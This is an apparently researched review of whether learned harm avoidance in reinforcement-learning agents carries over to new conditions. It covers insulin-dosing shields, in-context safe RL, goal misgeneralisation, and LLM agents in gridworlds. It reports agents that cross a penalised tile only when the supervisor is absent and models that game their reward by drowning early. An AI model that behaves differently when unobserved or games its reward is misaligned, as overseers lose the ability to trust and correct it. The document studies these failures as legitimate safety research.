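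Two other rules apply at lower glucose levels. Below 60 mg/dL, the shield stops using forecasts, blocks all insulin and has the patient eat carbohydrate, for example 15 grams. Between 60 and 80, it switches off and leaves the decision to the policy, because small forecast errors made the shield overreact in that range. The shield is therefore off for readings from 60 to 70, which already count as low.

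The shield can adapt to a new patient because its forecasting model adapts. The model contains several fixed networks, each of which describes one way glucose might change over time. It calculates the weighted mixture of these networks that would have best predicted the patient's recent readings, then uses that mixture for the forecast. The average error was 2.8 mg/dL over two hours, well below the 10 mg/dL margin between the shield's lower threshold and the clinical limit of 70 mg/dL.

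If the forecast is more than 10 mg/dL too high with probability at most α, this margin guarantees that an action that passes the check keeps glucose at 70 mg/dL or above for the forecast period with probability at least 1 − α. The agent sometimes takes an action that failed the check, which the guarantee does not cover. Kwon and colleagues add that an unannounced meal or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts.

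The shield had very different effects on different groups. These are the changes in time in range, in percentage points:

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
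| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

The headline gains of 13 to 14 per cent for strong algorithms such as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO are for type 2 with a pump. Averaged over the three types, PPO-Lagrangian gained about 9 points and CPO about 8. Both reached a time in range of about 87 per cent, close to what they had achieved on the training patient without a shield. This doesn't quite prove that the gap closed, since a shield might also improve the training patient's results.

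In patients without a pump, the shield also made glucose less stable under PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. Time in range rose by less than one percentage point for RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, so it is doubtful whether the shield helped in those two cases.

### Did the policies forget to avoid harm, or misjudge their actions?

A policy could fail on a new patient because it doesn't treat low glucose as something to avoid, or because it misjudges what a dose will do. Suppose a dose lowers the training patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL and a more sensitive patient's by 80. If both start at 140, the first ends at a safe 90 and the second at a dangerous 60. The policy may be steering both towards the same safe level, but its inputs don't directly give the second patient's sensitivity.

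A comparison with a simpler shield suggests that misjudged doses were a large part of the problem. Kwon and colleagues also tried a rule-based shield, which overrides the policy at fixed levels of glucose and active insulin and makes no forecasts. It often made patients worse. It responded to high glucose with a large dose, which overshot and caused low glucose, and then recommended food, which started the cycle again. This shield had explicit rules about which glucose levels to avoid but no estimate of where glucose was heading. In most settings, the shield that forecast glucose did better. The two shields also differ in other ways, such as how firmly they override the policy, so forecasting may not explain the whole difference.

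The recovery depended on both the policy and the shield. The shield doesn't change the policy's weights, so an unseen patient would face the same risk as before if someone switched it off. But the shield can only choose among actions that are already likely under the policy. With PCPO, which rarely proposed good actions, time in range stayed between 35 and 45 per cent. The rule-based shield sometimes did better with such weak policies because it could override them outright. The stronger policies had learned doses that were safe for one patient, and the shield corrected those doses for another.

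### Agents that adapt from their own history

A policy could make that correction itself if it remembered how its earlier actions turned out. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* trains such agents with a method called SCARED. In its simplest environment, the agent starts at the centre of a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles. It observes only its own position. Entering an obstacle incurs a penalty of 1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent plays 50 episodes of up to 30 steps on the same layout.

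Since the obstacles are invisible, no policy could reliably avoid them in the first episode. At best, an agent starts with a good method for finding them. Its network is a transformer, the type used in language models. The weights stay fixed throughout, but at every step the network receives a long record of earlier positions, actions, rewards and costs on this layout. If the agent incurred a cost in some cell during the second episode, the network can use that record to choose a different route in the third.

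Training teaches the network to use the record, by running it for many episodes on each of many layouts. It maximises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}[G_k]\;-\;\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[C_k]-d\big)$$

where G_k and C_k are the return and total cost of episode k, and d is the cost limit. An episode below the limit earns no credit, so a cheap later episode can't make up for an expensive early one. The weight λ rises according to the episode that exceeds the limit by most. The agent also receives the remaining budget as an input, which allows a user to set a different limit at test time.

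The test moves the obstacles and the goal outwards. The chance of placing an obstacle in a cell is proportional to e^(−0.5x) in training and e^(0.5x) in the test, where x is the cell's distance from the centre. A cell four steps from the centre is therefore about seven times less likely than the centre cell to get an obstacle in training, and about seven times more likely in the test.

The paper proves that the two distributions stop overlapping as the factor, set to 0.5 here, grows towards infinity. At 0.5 they overlap a lot, because every cell can contain an obstacle in both. With 25 obstacles on 81 cells, the agent must have met many of them near the edge during training. The test changes how often layouts occur, so it is milder than the mirrored lava grid, where the hazard appears somewhere it could never have been during training.

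In the test, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell as episodes accumulated, both in the grid and in continuous versions with a simulated robot. Two comparison methods, SafeMeta and a version of MAML with a cost penalty, update their weights on each new task but keep no record across episodes. Neither reliably became safer. A third, Safe AD, uses a record of past episodes, like SCARED, but learns by imitating the training histories of PPO-Lagrangian. It adapted more slowly than SCARED in the grid and failed to reduce its cost in the continuous versions.

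### Adding a shield to an agent with a memory

Even with the record, a frozen network may choose an action that is likely to exceed the budget. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a shield to SCARED. Four networks estimate the total future cost of each action, and the shield uses the highest estimate. If that estimate exceeds the remaining budget by x, the shield multiplies the action's weight by e^(−x). For example, an action with a predicted cost of 5 keeps about 14 per cent of its weight when 3 units of budget remain.

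Unlike Jin and colleagues' shield, this one receives no map of the new layout. It learned from the same training layouts as the policy and has to infer the danger from the same record. The averages over 100 test tasks were:

| Task | What changes | SCARED: return, cost | With shield: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Obstacles and goal towards the edge | 0.62, 1.66 | 0.90, 0.87 |
| Ant robot | Hidden speed limit | 247.8, 1.34 | 324.4, 0.34 |
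| HalfCheetah robot | Hidden speed limit | 252.8, 1.84 | 154.3, 0.35 |

In the grid, the agent found the goal in 90 per cent of episodes, up from 62 per cent, and obstacle hits almost halved. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the shield made the agent safer but much slower. Kwon and colleagues think this may be because predictions of HalfCheetah's next state were the least accurate. SafeMeta earned more reward there, but its average cost was around 6, against a limit of 1.

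When the Point and Car robots had to find hidden goals among hidden hazards, the shield increased the cost at first. It was safer from the third episode onwards for Point, reducing the average cost from 4.0 to 3.0, and from the second episode onwards for Car, reducing it from 2.95 to 2.4.

The shield's success in the grid is evidence that SCARED's policy was not using all the information available to it. The layout and the record were the same with and without the shield, and explicitly comparing predicted cost with the remaining budget was enough to prevent many of the hits. In the diabetes study, by contrast, the shield had extra information about the patient, because it calculated a forecast from readings that the policy did not retain.

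### Low average costs can hide violations

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) counted the episodes that went over budget and averaged the cost. They retrained Safe AD on histories from a hand-designed teacher that searches for the goal more cautiously when less budget remains. They also tested A-Lag, their own variant of Safe AD, and CDT, another transformer that takes a target return and a cost budget as inputs. They did not test SCARED.

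A-Lag uses the Lagrangian method after deployment. It starts each new task with λ = 0 and adjusts λ after every episode, without changing the network's weights. A higher λ makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely in the next episode.

| Task | Safe AD: episodes over budget | A-Lag: episodes over budget | CDT: episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, hazards towards the edge | 13.9% | 13.7% | 19.5% |
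| Car, hazards towards the edge | 20.7% | 16.4% | 27.0% |
| HalfCheetah, new speed limit | 12.3% | 15.8% | 23.9% |
| Ant, new speed limit | 35.6% | 18.4% | 36.4% |

With the Point robot, Safe AD's average cost was low, at 10.0 against budgets of 10 to 50, but about one episode in seven exceeded its budget. Those episodes went over by an average of 30 unsafe steps, out of a maximum of 75. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD but exceeded the budget more often.

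On Ant, A-Lag went over budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by about 12 each time instead of 6, so the total excess was about the same. Part of A-Lag's advantage comes from doing less, since its final return on Ant was 18 per cent lower. In the grid, CDT had the fewest violations of the three methods, at 10.8 per cent, but it almost never found the goal.

Safe AD did clearly better in the grid when the teacher's budget varied between training histories than when the teacher always had the largest budget. It found the goal more often, hit about 0.8 fewer obstacles per episode and exceeded its budget less often. On the other tasks, varied budgets sometimes raised the cost and sometimes lowered it.

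### Which changes did the most damage?

The diabetes study measures the damage most directly, because it compares the same policies on training and unseen patients. The hardest diabetes type varied by algorithm. Without the shield, time in range was lowest in type 1 for CUP, in type 2 with a pump for FOCOPS and RCPO, and in type 2 without a pump for CPO, CRPO and both Lagrangian methods. These unshielded figures are calculated by subtracting the shield's gain from each shielded result.

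The experiments with hidden layouts and speed limits compare methods on changed tasks, but the figures above don't include the same agents' results on their training tasks, so we can't tell how much of the cost the change caused. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* treats new speed limits as the easier change because they lie within the range used in training, whereas obstacles near the edge require the agent to extrapolate. Yet Safe AD exceeded its budget most often on Ant, where only the speed limit was new. The budgets there were smaller, from 0 to 15, so this may reflect the tighter budgets as much as a harder change.

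Safety probably depends more on whether the agent can detect a change before causing harm than on how much the test conditions differ from training. An agent with working sensors could see that a hazard had moved. But it can't recognise a more sensitive patient until the insulin takes effect, or detect a hidden obstacle until it hits it. Memory helps only after that, which is acceptable when a collision uses one unit of a budget of ten, but not when the first collision destroys the robot.

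Kwon and colleagues found that the shield on SCARED kept the average cost within the limit at most budgets. The violations came mainly at budgets close to zero, where a small error in the predicted cost is enough to break the limit. This matters for true catastrophes because their budget is zero.

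## Experiments that separate harm from the penalised state

In most of the experiments so far, the harmful states were also the penalised ones. Lava, for example, burned the agent and lowered its score, so an agent that avoided lava could have learned to avoid the harm or only the penalty. To tell which, a test must either include a harm that carries no penalty or change a feature that always accompanied the penalty in training.

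### A tile that costs nothing when nobody is watching

Leike and colleagues separated harm from penalty in their absent supervisor environment. The shortest path to the goal crosses a yellow tile, and a longer path goes round it. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The agent loses 30 points of reward for stepping on the tile only if the supervisor is present, but the hidden performance function subtracts 30 points either way.

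A2C and Rainbow both earned high rewards, and both took the short path across the tile when the supervisor was absent. Suppose that crossing the tile saves six steps, worth six points. Crossing then lowers the return by 24 points (6 − 30 = −24) when the supervisor is present and raises it by 6 when the supervisor is absent. The policy with the highest return therefore crosses only when the supervisor is absent, which is half of all episodes, and each crossing lowers its hidden score by 24 points.

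This is arguably not a failure to generalise, because the agent trained on both cases, learned that the tile carried no penalty in one of them, and did what the reward encouraged. Leike and colleagues expected readers to find the test unfair. They reply that designers will sometimes get rewards wrong, and that they want agents "not to follow the objective to the letter, but rather in spirit". They also accept that A2C and Rainbow have no mechanism for this.

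The objection is right about generalisation, but the result still shows how narrow learned avoidance can be. The agents trained for a million steps in episodes of at most 100 steps, so they played at least 10,000 episodes, about half of them with the supervisor present. They learned to stay off the tile in those supervised episodes without becoming generally reluctant to step on it. A designer who penalises only the harm a sensor detects should expect a similar result if the agent gets to try places the sensor doesn't cover.

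A stricter test of generalisation would keep the supervisor present throughout training and remove it only in the test. The policies "stay off the tile" and "stay off the tile when watched" would then earn the same return in training, so the test result would depend on which one the network's inductive biases favoured.

Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections as a possible remedy. If the agent could not see whether the supervisor was present, and the supervisor inspected with probability q, crossing the tile would be worth 6 − 30q on average, so the agent would stay off it whenever q was above 0.2. A penalty of 300 would lower that threshold to 0.02. But the remedy works only while the agent cannot predict inspections.

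### Damage that never carries a penalty

In another environment from the same suite, a box stands in the agent's way. On the quickest route, the agent pushes the box somewhere it can't retrieve it from. A longer route avoids this. The hidden score subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, but the reward counts only the steps and the goal. A2C and Rainbow both ignored the box's position. Nothing in training penalised irreversible damage, so the agents had no avoidance to generalise. A more informative experiment would penalise one kind of damage, such as breaking a vase, and test the agent on another.

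Shah and colleagues studied a harm that carries no penalty but eventually reduces the reward. Their agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. Once the agent became good at chopping, it usually cleared the whole grid. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. It could recover only because trees still grew back slowly on a cleared grid. When Shah and colleagues reduced regrowth on a cleared grid to zero, the agent drove the trees permanently extinct. Lost reward can therefore teach an agent to avoid harm, as a penalty would, only if the damage is reversible and the agent is still learning.

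### Would an agent that avoids hazards spare a vase?

Safety Gym also includes harms that carry no penalty. In level 1 of the Goal task, Ray and colleagues penalise the robot for entering hazards but not for hitting the single vase. Level 1 of the Push task has one pillar that the robot can hit without penalty. If avoidance spreads from penalised objects to other fragile or solid ones, a robot that learned to avoid hazards should also avoid the vase.

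Safety Gym's standard scores include a separate cost for each kind of object under a constraint, but they don't count contact with unconstrained objects. To test whether an agent avoids a vase that carries no penalty, a researcher would have to add a counter for contact with it. The researcher would also have to compare constrained agents with unconstrained ones, because even an agent trained without any cost has a reason to steer round an object that blocks its way, such as a pillar. The comparison would be most useful per metre travelled, because constrained agents often move less.

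The design of the sensors suggests that there would be little difference. In Safety-Gymnasium's version of the Goal task, the policy receives 16 lidar readings for the goal, 16 for hazards and 16 for vases. The first layer of a standard network multiplies each group of readings by its own weights:

$$h = W_{\text{goal}}\,x_{\text{goal}} + W_{\text{hazard}}\,x_{\text{hazard}} + W_{\text{vase}}\,x_{\text{vase}} + \dots$$

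Here each x is a group of readings, each W is the weights for that group, and h is the layer's output. The robot incurs a cost only when it is inside a hazard, and the hazard readings reflect this, so training can adjust W_hazard consistently towards avoidance. The vase is placed at random relative to the hazards, so its readings carry almost no information about the cost, and the adjustments to W_vase roughly cancel out. After training, a vase can influence the policy only through W_vase, which the cost barely changed, so avoidance learned through W_hazard does not transfer to vases. This is an inference from the design, not an experimental result.

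A remark in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021) supports the inference. In the original Safety Gym, the goal marker and the correct button appear on the same lidar channel. The paper says a policy trained to follow the marker would therefore transfer perfectly to the button task, so the researchers split the channel to make the problem harder. If vases and hazards shared a channel, avoidance should transfer in the same way. But the designer would then have already classified vases as dangerous, so the agent would not need to recognise a new danger.

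More detailed sensors don't remove the barrier to avoidance spreading between kinds of object if each kind still has its own readings. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (2022) used 64 lidar readings per kind of object, which gave the robot more information about shape but kept the kinds separate. A camera removes the barrier because the same detectors process every object. Whether avoidance spreads then depends on which objects the network represents similarly.

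Levels 1 and 2 of the Goal task provide the same set of readings, so a researcher could freeze a policy trained at level 1 and run it at level 2, where there are ten vases and hitting them is penalised. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that does this, or that tests a trained agent on a kind of hazard absent from its training, though the literature is too large to be certain. *SafeDojo* (2026) comes fairly close. It trains robot arms on demonstrations from level I of a benchmark and tests them on level II without further data. But level II only puts the obstacles in new places along the arm's path, so the kind of hazard stays the same.

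### Goals and the cues that accompany them

It is less clear whether anyone has changed a hazard's colour between training and test, but researchers have run similar experiments with goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained with a correct reward in environments where another feature accompanied the goal, then tested in environments where the two were separated.

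| Environment | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | The goal is a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89 per cent of the time |
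| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the maze with a line, the agent followed colour rather than shape in 89 per cent of 102 trials. An agent in the lava grid that learned about red lava in the same way might avoid a red carpet and walk into black lava.

Later work supports the CoinRun result. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end and then moved the coin. The agent still collected it in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50 per cent, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin on the way. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own replication, the agent's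 average reward over 1,000 episodes barely changed.

The same control would be useful for hazards. A researcher could remove the lava from the agent's observation but leave it in the environment, then compare catastrophe rates. If the rate hardly rose, the agent must have been avoiding lava for some reason other than seeing it.

### How much variety breaks the link

The CoinRun agents pursued the coin far more reliably in the test when just 2 per cent of their training levels had randomly placed coins, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

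In the cheese maze, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. The amount of variety needed may therefore differ between environments.

The training levels also have to vary in a way that distinguishes the real goal from a false one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sorts levels of keys and chests by whether they do this. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them a little too early but still opens the chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for useless keys, which lowers its reward. Even ten thousand levels of the first kind would provide little information about which goal the agent had learned.

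A warning system may not detect the problem either. PPO trains a policy and a second network, the critic, which predicts the return. In CoinRun, the critic predicted the highest return near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The policy and the critic had learned from the same episodes but relied on different cues. Kenton and colleagues' warning score for CoinRun used value estimates, so it might have had a similar weakness.

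### When a penalty teaches the wrong lesson

Shah and colleagues also report two cases in which the agent received penalties. In Monster Gridworld, the agent gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. Shields earn no reward but are useful while monsters are around.

Shah and colleagues trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields and neglected the apples, although less completely than if it had valued only shields. The penalty had taught it a protective habit that continued without the danger. Here it only missed some apples, but the same habit could be harmful if the protection itself did damage. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps had experienced the period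 after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

The other case is worse because the agent kept incurring the penalty. In a 3D world, the agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed each episode, and received a penalty for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner bot sometimes showed the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. In the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed this bot too, and did far worse than one that moved at random.

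The agent observes its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. Shah and colleagues wanted it to try the first few spheres, see the penalty and start exploring. But following the partner had led to the correct spheres in training, so the agent had little reason to learn to abandon a partner when penalties arrived. Seeing a penalty after deployment helps a frozen policy only if training has taught it how to respond. Shah and colleagues mention training with a wider range of partners as a possible fix.

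These cases show that the problem can occur, but not how often. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it, though they found the anti-expert failure in an existing agent. They call for work to estimate how many of the features that stay fixed in training cause such failures when they change.

### Do results about rewards apply to penalties?

A penalty is a negative reward, so if a hazard and some other cue always appear together, training cannot separate them, just as it could not separate the coin from the end of the level in CoinRun. The CoinRun agents still dodged obstacles as they ran past the coin, but this is weak evidence that avoidance generalises better than goals do, because the test moved only the coin and the agents had trained with the same kinds of obstacles.

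Those obstacles carried no explicit penalty either. In the original game, as *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, the coin is the only reward, and touching an obstacle ends the level. An agent that dies can't reach the coin or the right-hand end, so avoiding obstacles helped with either goal.

Avoidance may be harder to correct than pursuit. A trained agent reaches coins in most episodes but rarely touches lava, so it collects much less evidence about a mistaken rule for lava. But an agent often loses little by avoiding too much. If there are other routes, it can avoid everything red with hardly any loss, whereas chasing everything yellow would waste much of its time. Training therefore puts less pressure on an agent to narrow its avoidance, and this broad avoidance could help it with unfamiliar hazards that resemble familiar ones. The experiments on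 goals don't test this.

### Reusing what an agent has learned about danger

Agents can also store knowledge of danger separately and reuse it, instead of relying on the policy. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a shield that does this with a table. Whenever an agent makes a catastrophic mistake, the shield adds the state and action to the table, and no agent that shares the table can take that action in that state again. The table works for any task in the same environment, and it never blocks a safe action as long as the agents identify their mistakes correctly.

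This shield prevents only the mistakes that have been recorded. In the five-by-five lava grid without walls, there are 80 ways to step from a neighbouring cell into the lava. If the state also includes the position of the goal, each of these occurs with 23 goal positions, so the table needs 1,840 entries, and the agents must step into the lava once to record each one. If the state records colour, lava of a new colour would need a new set of entries. Shperberg and colleagues point out that a trained network could replace the table and generalise to new mistakes, but it might also block safe actions or fail to block a recorded mistake.

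Ray and colleagues' conjecture that safety requirements transfer between tasks concerns this kind of learned and reusable knowledge. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, tested part of it with a cost function that a network learns from feedback:

1. An agent runs some episodes, and an evaluator examines those that contain unfamiliar states.
2. The evaluator divides each episode into segments and labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it.
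3. Every state and action in a segment receives the segment's label, and a network learns to predict the labels.
4. The learned cost is 1 where the network puts the probability of "safe" below one half, and 0 elsewhere. The agent then trains on this cost with PPO-Lagrangian, and the cycle repeats.

With enough data, the predicted probability that a given action in a given state is safe approaches

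$$\frac{G}{G+B}$$

where G and B measure how often that state and action occur together in safe and in unsafe segments. If a harmless state occurs 10 times in safe segments and 30 times in unsafe ones, its probability is 0.25, and the cost function wrongly marks it as unsafe. The errors go only in this direction, so a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true one. But the proof assumes that every state occurs in the feedback. A new hazard breaks that assumption, and the proof then gives no guarantee about it.

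Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function with the simple Point robot and used it, unchanged, to train the four-legged Doggo from scratch. They left Point's own speed and acceleration out of the cost function's inputs, so that it depended only on the readings for goals, boundaries and obstacles. In the Circle task, the robot must stay within certain boundaries and any violation counts as a failure. In the Goal task, the limit is a cost of 40 per episode. The averages over three seeds were:

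| Doggo's task | Trained with the true cost: return, safety | Trained with the reused cost: return, safety |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2.69, violations in 0.63% of steps | 2.00, violations in 0.18% of steps |
| Goal | 1.45, cost of 40.9 | 1.20, cost of 37.3 |

Doggo was at least as safe with the reused cost function as with the true one, but its return was 26 per cent lower on Circle and 17 per cent lower on Goal. Chirra and colleagues call the results comparable. On Circle, the evaluator labelled whole episodes, so the cost function may have marked harmless states as unsafe and made Doggo more cautious.

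The Goal result is harder to interpret. Doggo's returns were very low compared with the 25 or so that Point earned on the same task, so it probably reached few targets. Chirra and colleagues also don't report what Doggo's cost would have been without any constraint, so it isn't clear how much the cost function reduced it. They acknowledge that feedback from people would be noisier than the feedback they used, which came from a script that knew the true cost and, on the Goal task, labelled every step.

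This experiment changed the robot but kept the task, the sensors and the hazards, while others changed the task. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trained a safety model on Safety Gym's Button task and froze it for the Goal task, after making the observations the same size. Hazards are the only penalised objects in the level 1 Goal task, and the level 1 Button task already penalises the robot for entering them, so the Goal task introduced no new kind of danger. The instinct networks paper took a policy trained without hazard zones and added a module that had already learned about them, but it also used only one kind of hazard.

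*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) supports the conjecture more directly. It uses SafeLife, a suite of grid worlds that scores the side effects of an agent's actions. The researchers trained a separate safety agent on one task, then used it without further training to guide agents on other tasks. On some measures, the guided agents matched or outperformed agents with a plain penalty in their reward, and they stayed competitive on side effects. In one environment, however, the plain-penalty agent generally did as well as the guided agents.

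## Language-model agents trained with penalties

The agents in the gridworld and robot experiments started from random weights, so they had no information about a hazard until they touched it. A language model has already learned a lot about lava, water and injury from text before anyone trains it to act. If a designer penalises it for touching lava, the penalty might strengthen a concept the model already has, such as staying away from anything that would destroy it. A model that learned this should also avoid black lava and pits, but nothing in a small network's training would lead it to do so.

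This only works if the model uses its knowledge when it acts, and often it doesn't. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) asked agents questions such as whether a command that deletes every file on a computer is dangerous, and they passed more than 98 per cent of the time. When they had to carry out tasks involving such risks, they passed less than 26 per cent of the time. More capable models and models trained to reason had the same problem. The paper proposes a kind of shield, a separate verifier that checks each proposed action using an abstract description of the situation.

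A penalty could narrow this gap by training the model to act on what it knows, or it could teach the model only to avoid one command in one setting.

### The gridworlds as text

Çağatan and Zhao turned the environments of Leike and colleagues into text, with one character per cell: A for the agent, L for lava, G for the goal. At each step the model receives the grid, the four possible moves and its last few moves, then writes out some reasoning and picks a move. The prompt leaves out the task, the rewards and the meaning of the other symbols, partly because a model that recognised the environment might repeat the safe answer.

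Four models ran without any training for 100 episodes each, with at most 50 steps per episode. The best possible average is about 40 in the lava world and 45 in island navigation.

| Model | Lava world, average score | Lava world, estimated share burned | Island navigation, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.93 | 78% | 43.70 |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.12 | 77% | 45.98 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.67 | 98% | 45.16 |
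| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.54 | 49% | 45.45 |

The shares burned are estimates based on the scores. Reaching the goal earns about 41 points, and burning on the sixth or seventh step earns about −56.5. The averages, and the spread of scores within each seed, fit a mixture of these two outcomes. Timeouts can't explain the failures, because a timeout scores −50 and the failures averaged below −50.

The models' written reasoning shows that they recognised the lava but misjudged their position, as in the GPT-5-mini episode described earlier. The start and goal are at opposite ends of the top row with three lava cells between them, so the agent has to go down, along and up again. Qwen3-235B-Instruct usually died after six or seven steps, which fits an agent that went under the lava and moved up one column too early, an error that a stronger aversion to lava would not have prevented.

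None of the 400 island episodes can have ended in the water, because a single drowning would have widened the spread of scores far beyond what Çağatan and Zhao report. But this is weak evidence that the agent is cautious, because it starts three moves from the nearest water and the direct route to the goal never passes next to any.

In the absent supervisor environment, all four models crossed the penalised tile whether or not the supervisor was there. Çağatan and Zhao count this as specification gaming, which seems too strong. The prompt gave the models no way to know that the tile carried a penalty, and an agent exploiting the lack of supervision would have crossed only when the supervisor was absent.

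Safe behaviour in these runs could also be accidental. In an environment that tested whether agents accept shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

Not telling models the task also lowered some scores. In another environment, where a boat should complete laps of a track, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to do this raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told, so the missing instructions explain only part of the difference between models.

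### What GRPO does with a penalty

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which judges each run against other runs from the same starting point:

1. The model plays several episodes from the same start, four in this study.
2. The algorithm adds up the reward R_i of each episode i and compares it with the rest of the group.
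3. It makes the choices in better-than-average episodes more probable and those in worse-than-average episodes less probable.

In the standard version, the comparison is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_4)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_4)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the four rewards are spread.

Because the formula divides by the spread, raising the penalty doesn't always make a catastrophe count for more. Suppose three episodes time out at −50 and the fourth touches lava on its third step. With a penalty of 50, the fourth scores −53, which the formula converts to −1.73, while the others become +0.58. If the penalty is 5,000, the fourth scores −5,003, but the converted values are exactly the same.

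The size of the penalty does matter when a group also contains a success. For example, a group might contain one episode that reaches the goal for 42 points, two timeouts and one death in the lava. With a penalty of 50, the formula gives 1.73 to the success, −0.55 to each timeout and −0.63 to the death, so training discourages dying in the lava only slightly more than running out of time. With a penalty of 5,000, the death gets −1.73, the success 0.61 and each timeout 0.56, so the model learns to stay out of the lava but learns very little about reaching the goal.

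Rare catastrophes are a problem here too. If one episode in a thousand ends in lava, only about one in 250 groups of four episodes contains an example to learn from.

### The lava world: success, but on which map?

Before training, the Qwen2.5 models had average scores between −52 and −60 in the lava world. After training, models of every size learned to reach the goal, and their validation scores stayed close to their training scores. Çağatan and Zhao call this their clearest success.

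Whether it counts as generalisation depends on the maps, and they don't state which ones they used. In the code that Leike and colleagues published, the environment always loads the original map unless the user switches on a test mode, which then picks at random between a higher and a lower bridge. The untrained scores suggest that the test mode was off:

- The untrained models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters averaged exactly −52 for every seed. An agent gets that score by walking right from the start and burning on its second step. In test mode, about half the episodes have no lava in the top row, and the same walk would have reached the goal.
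- In one successful episode, GPT-5-mini hesitated near the lava and still arrived in ten steps. On the test map that has lava in the top row, the shortest safe route takes ten steps, which leaves no room for hesitation.

So the models were probably trained and validated on the same map. If so, the penalty trained them to avoid lava on that map, but the result doesn't show whether they would avoid it if the bridge were in a different place. Running the trained models once in test mode would answer that question.

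### Models that headed for the water

Results were much worse in island navigation, where the models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the models confused water with the goal, because entering either one ends the episode. Drowning early also avoided the one-point penalty for each further step, so it scored about −3, compared with −50 for a timeout. If the agent drowns in one episode of a group of four and times out in the other three, GRPO assigns the drowning episode an advantage of +1.73.

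The water probably carried no penalty. In Leike and colleagues' code, entering the water subtracts 50 from the hidden score and nothing from the reward. The untrained Qwen2.5 models averaged between −2 and −8 on the island. These scores are consistent with the models drowning early without a penalty, because a penalty of 50 would have pushed the scores below −50. If there was no penalty, the island is a specification problem, although Çağatan and Zhao treat it as a case where the reward and the hidden score coincide.

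The models therefore avoided lava, which carried a 50-point penalty, and sought out water, which carried none. The maps also differ, which could explain some of the difference in behaviour, but the missing penalty is the simplest explanation. Whatever the models had learned about drowning from text did not keep them out of the water. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model did learn to reach the goal and scored about 45, but other runs of the same model did not.

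Designers can also reward a safe way of giving up. The island offered none, and drowning was the quickest way to stop losing points. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that when only success earns reward, a long-shot attempt always beats a safe fallback. With rewards of 1 for success, 0.3 for the fallback and 0 for failure, the model should give up whenever its chance of success is below 30 per cent. They found that just adding such a reward was brittle because the training process handled it badly, and they designed a method called GracefulRL to fix this.

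### A larger model learns when the penalty applies

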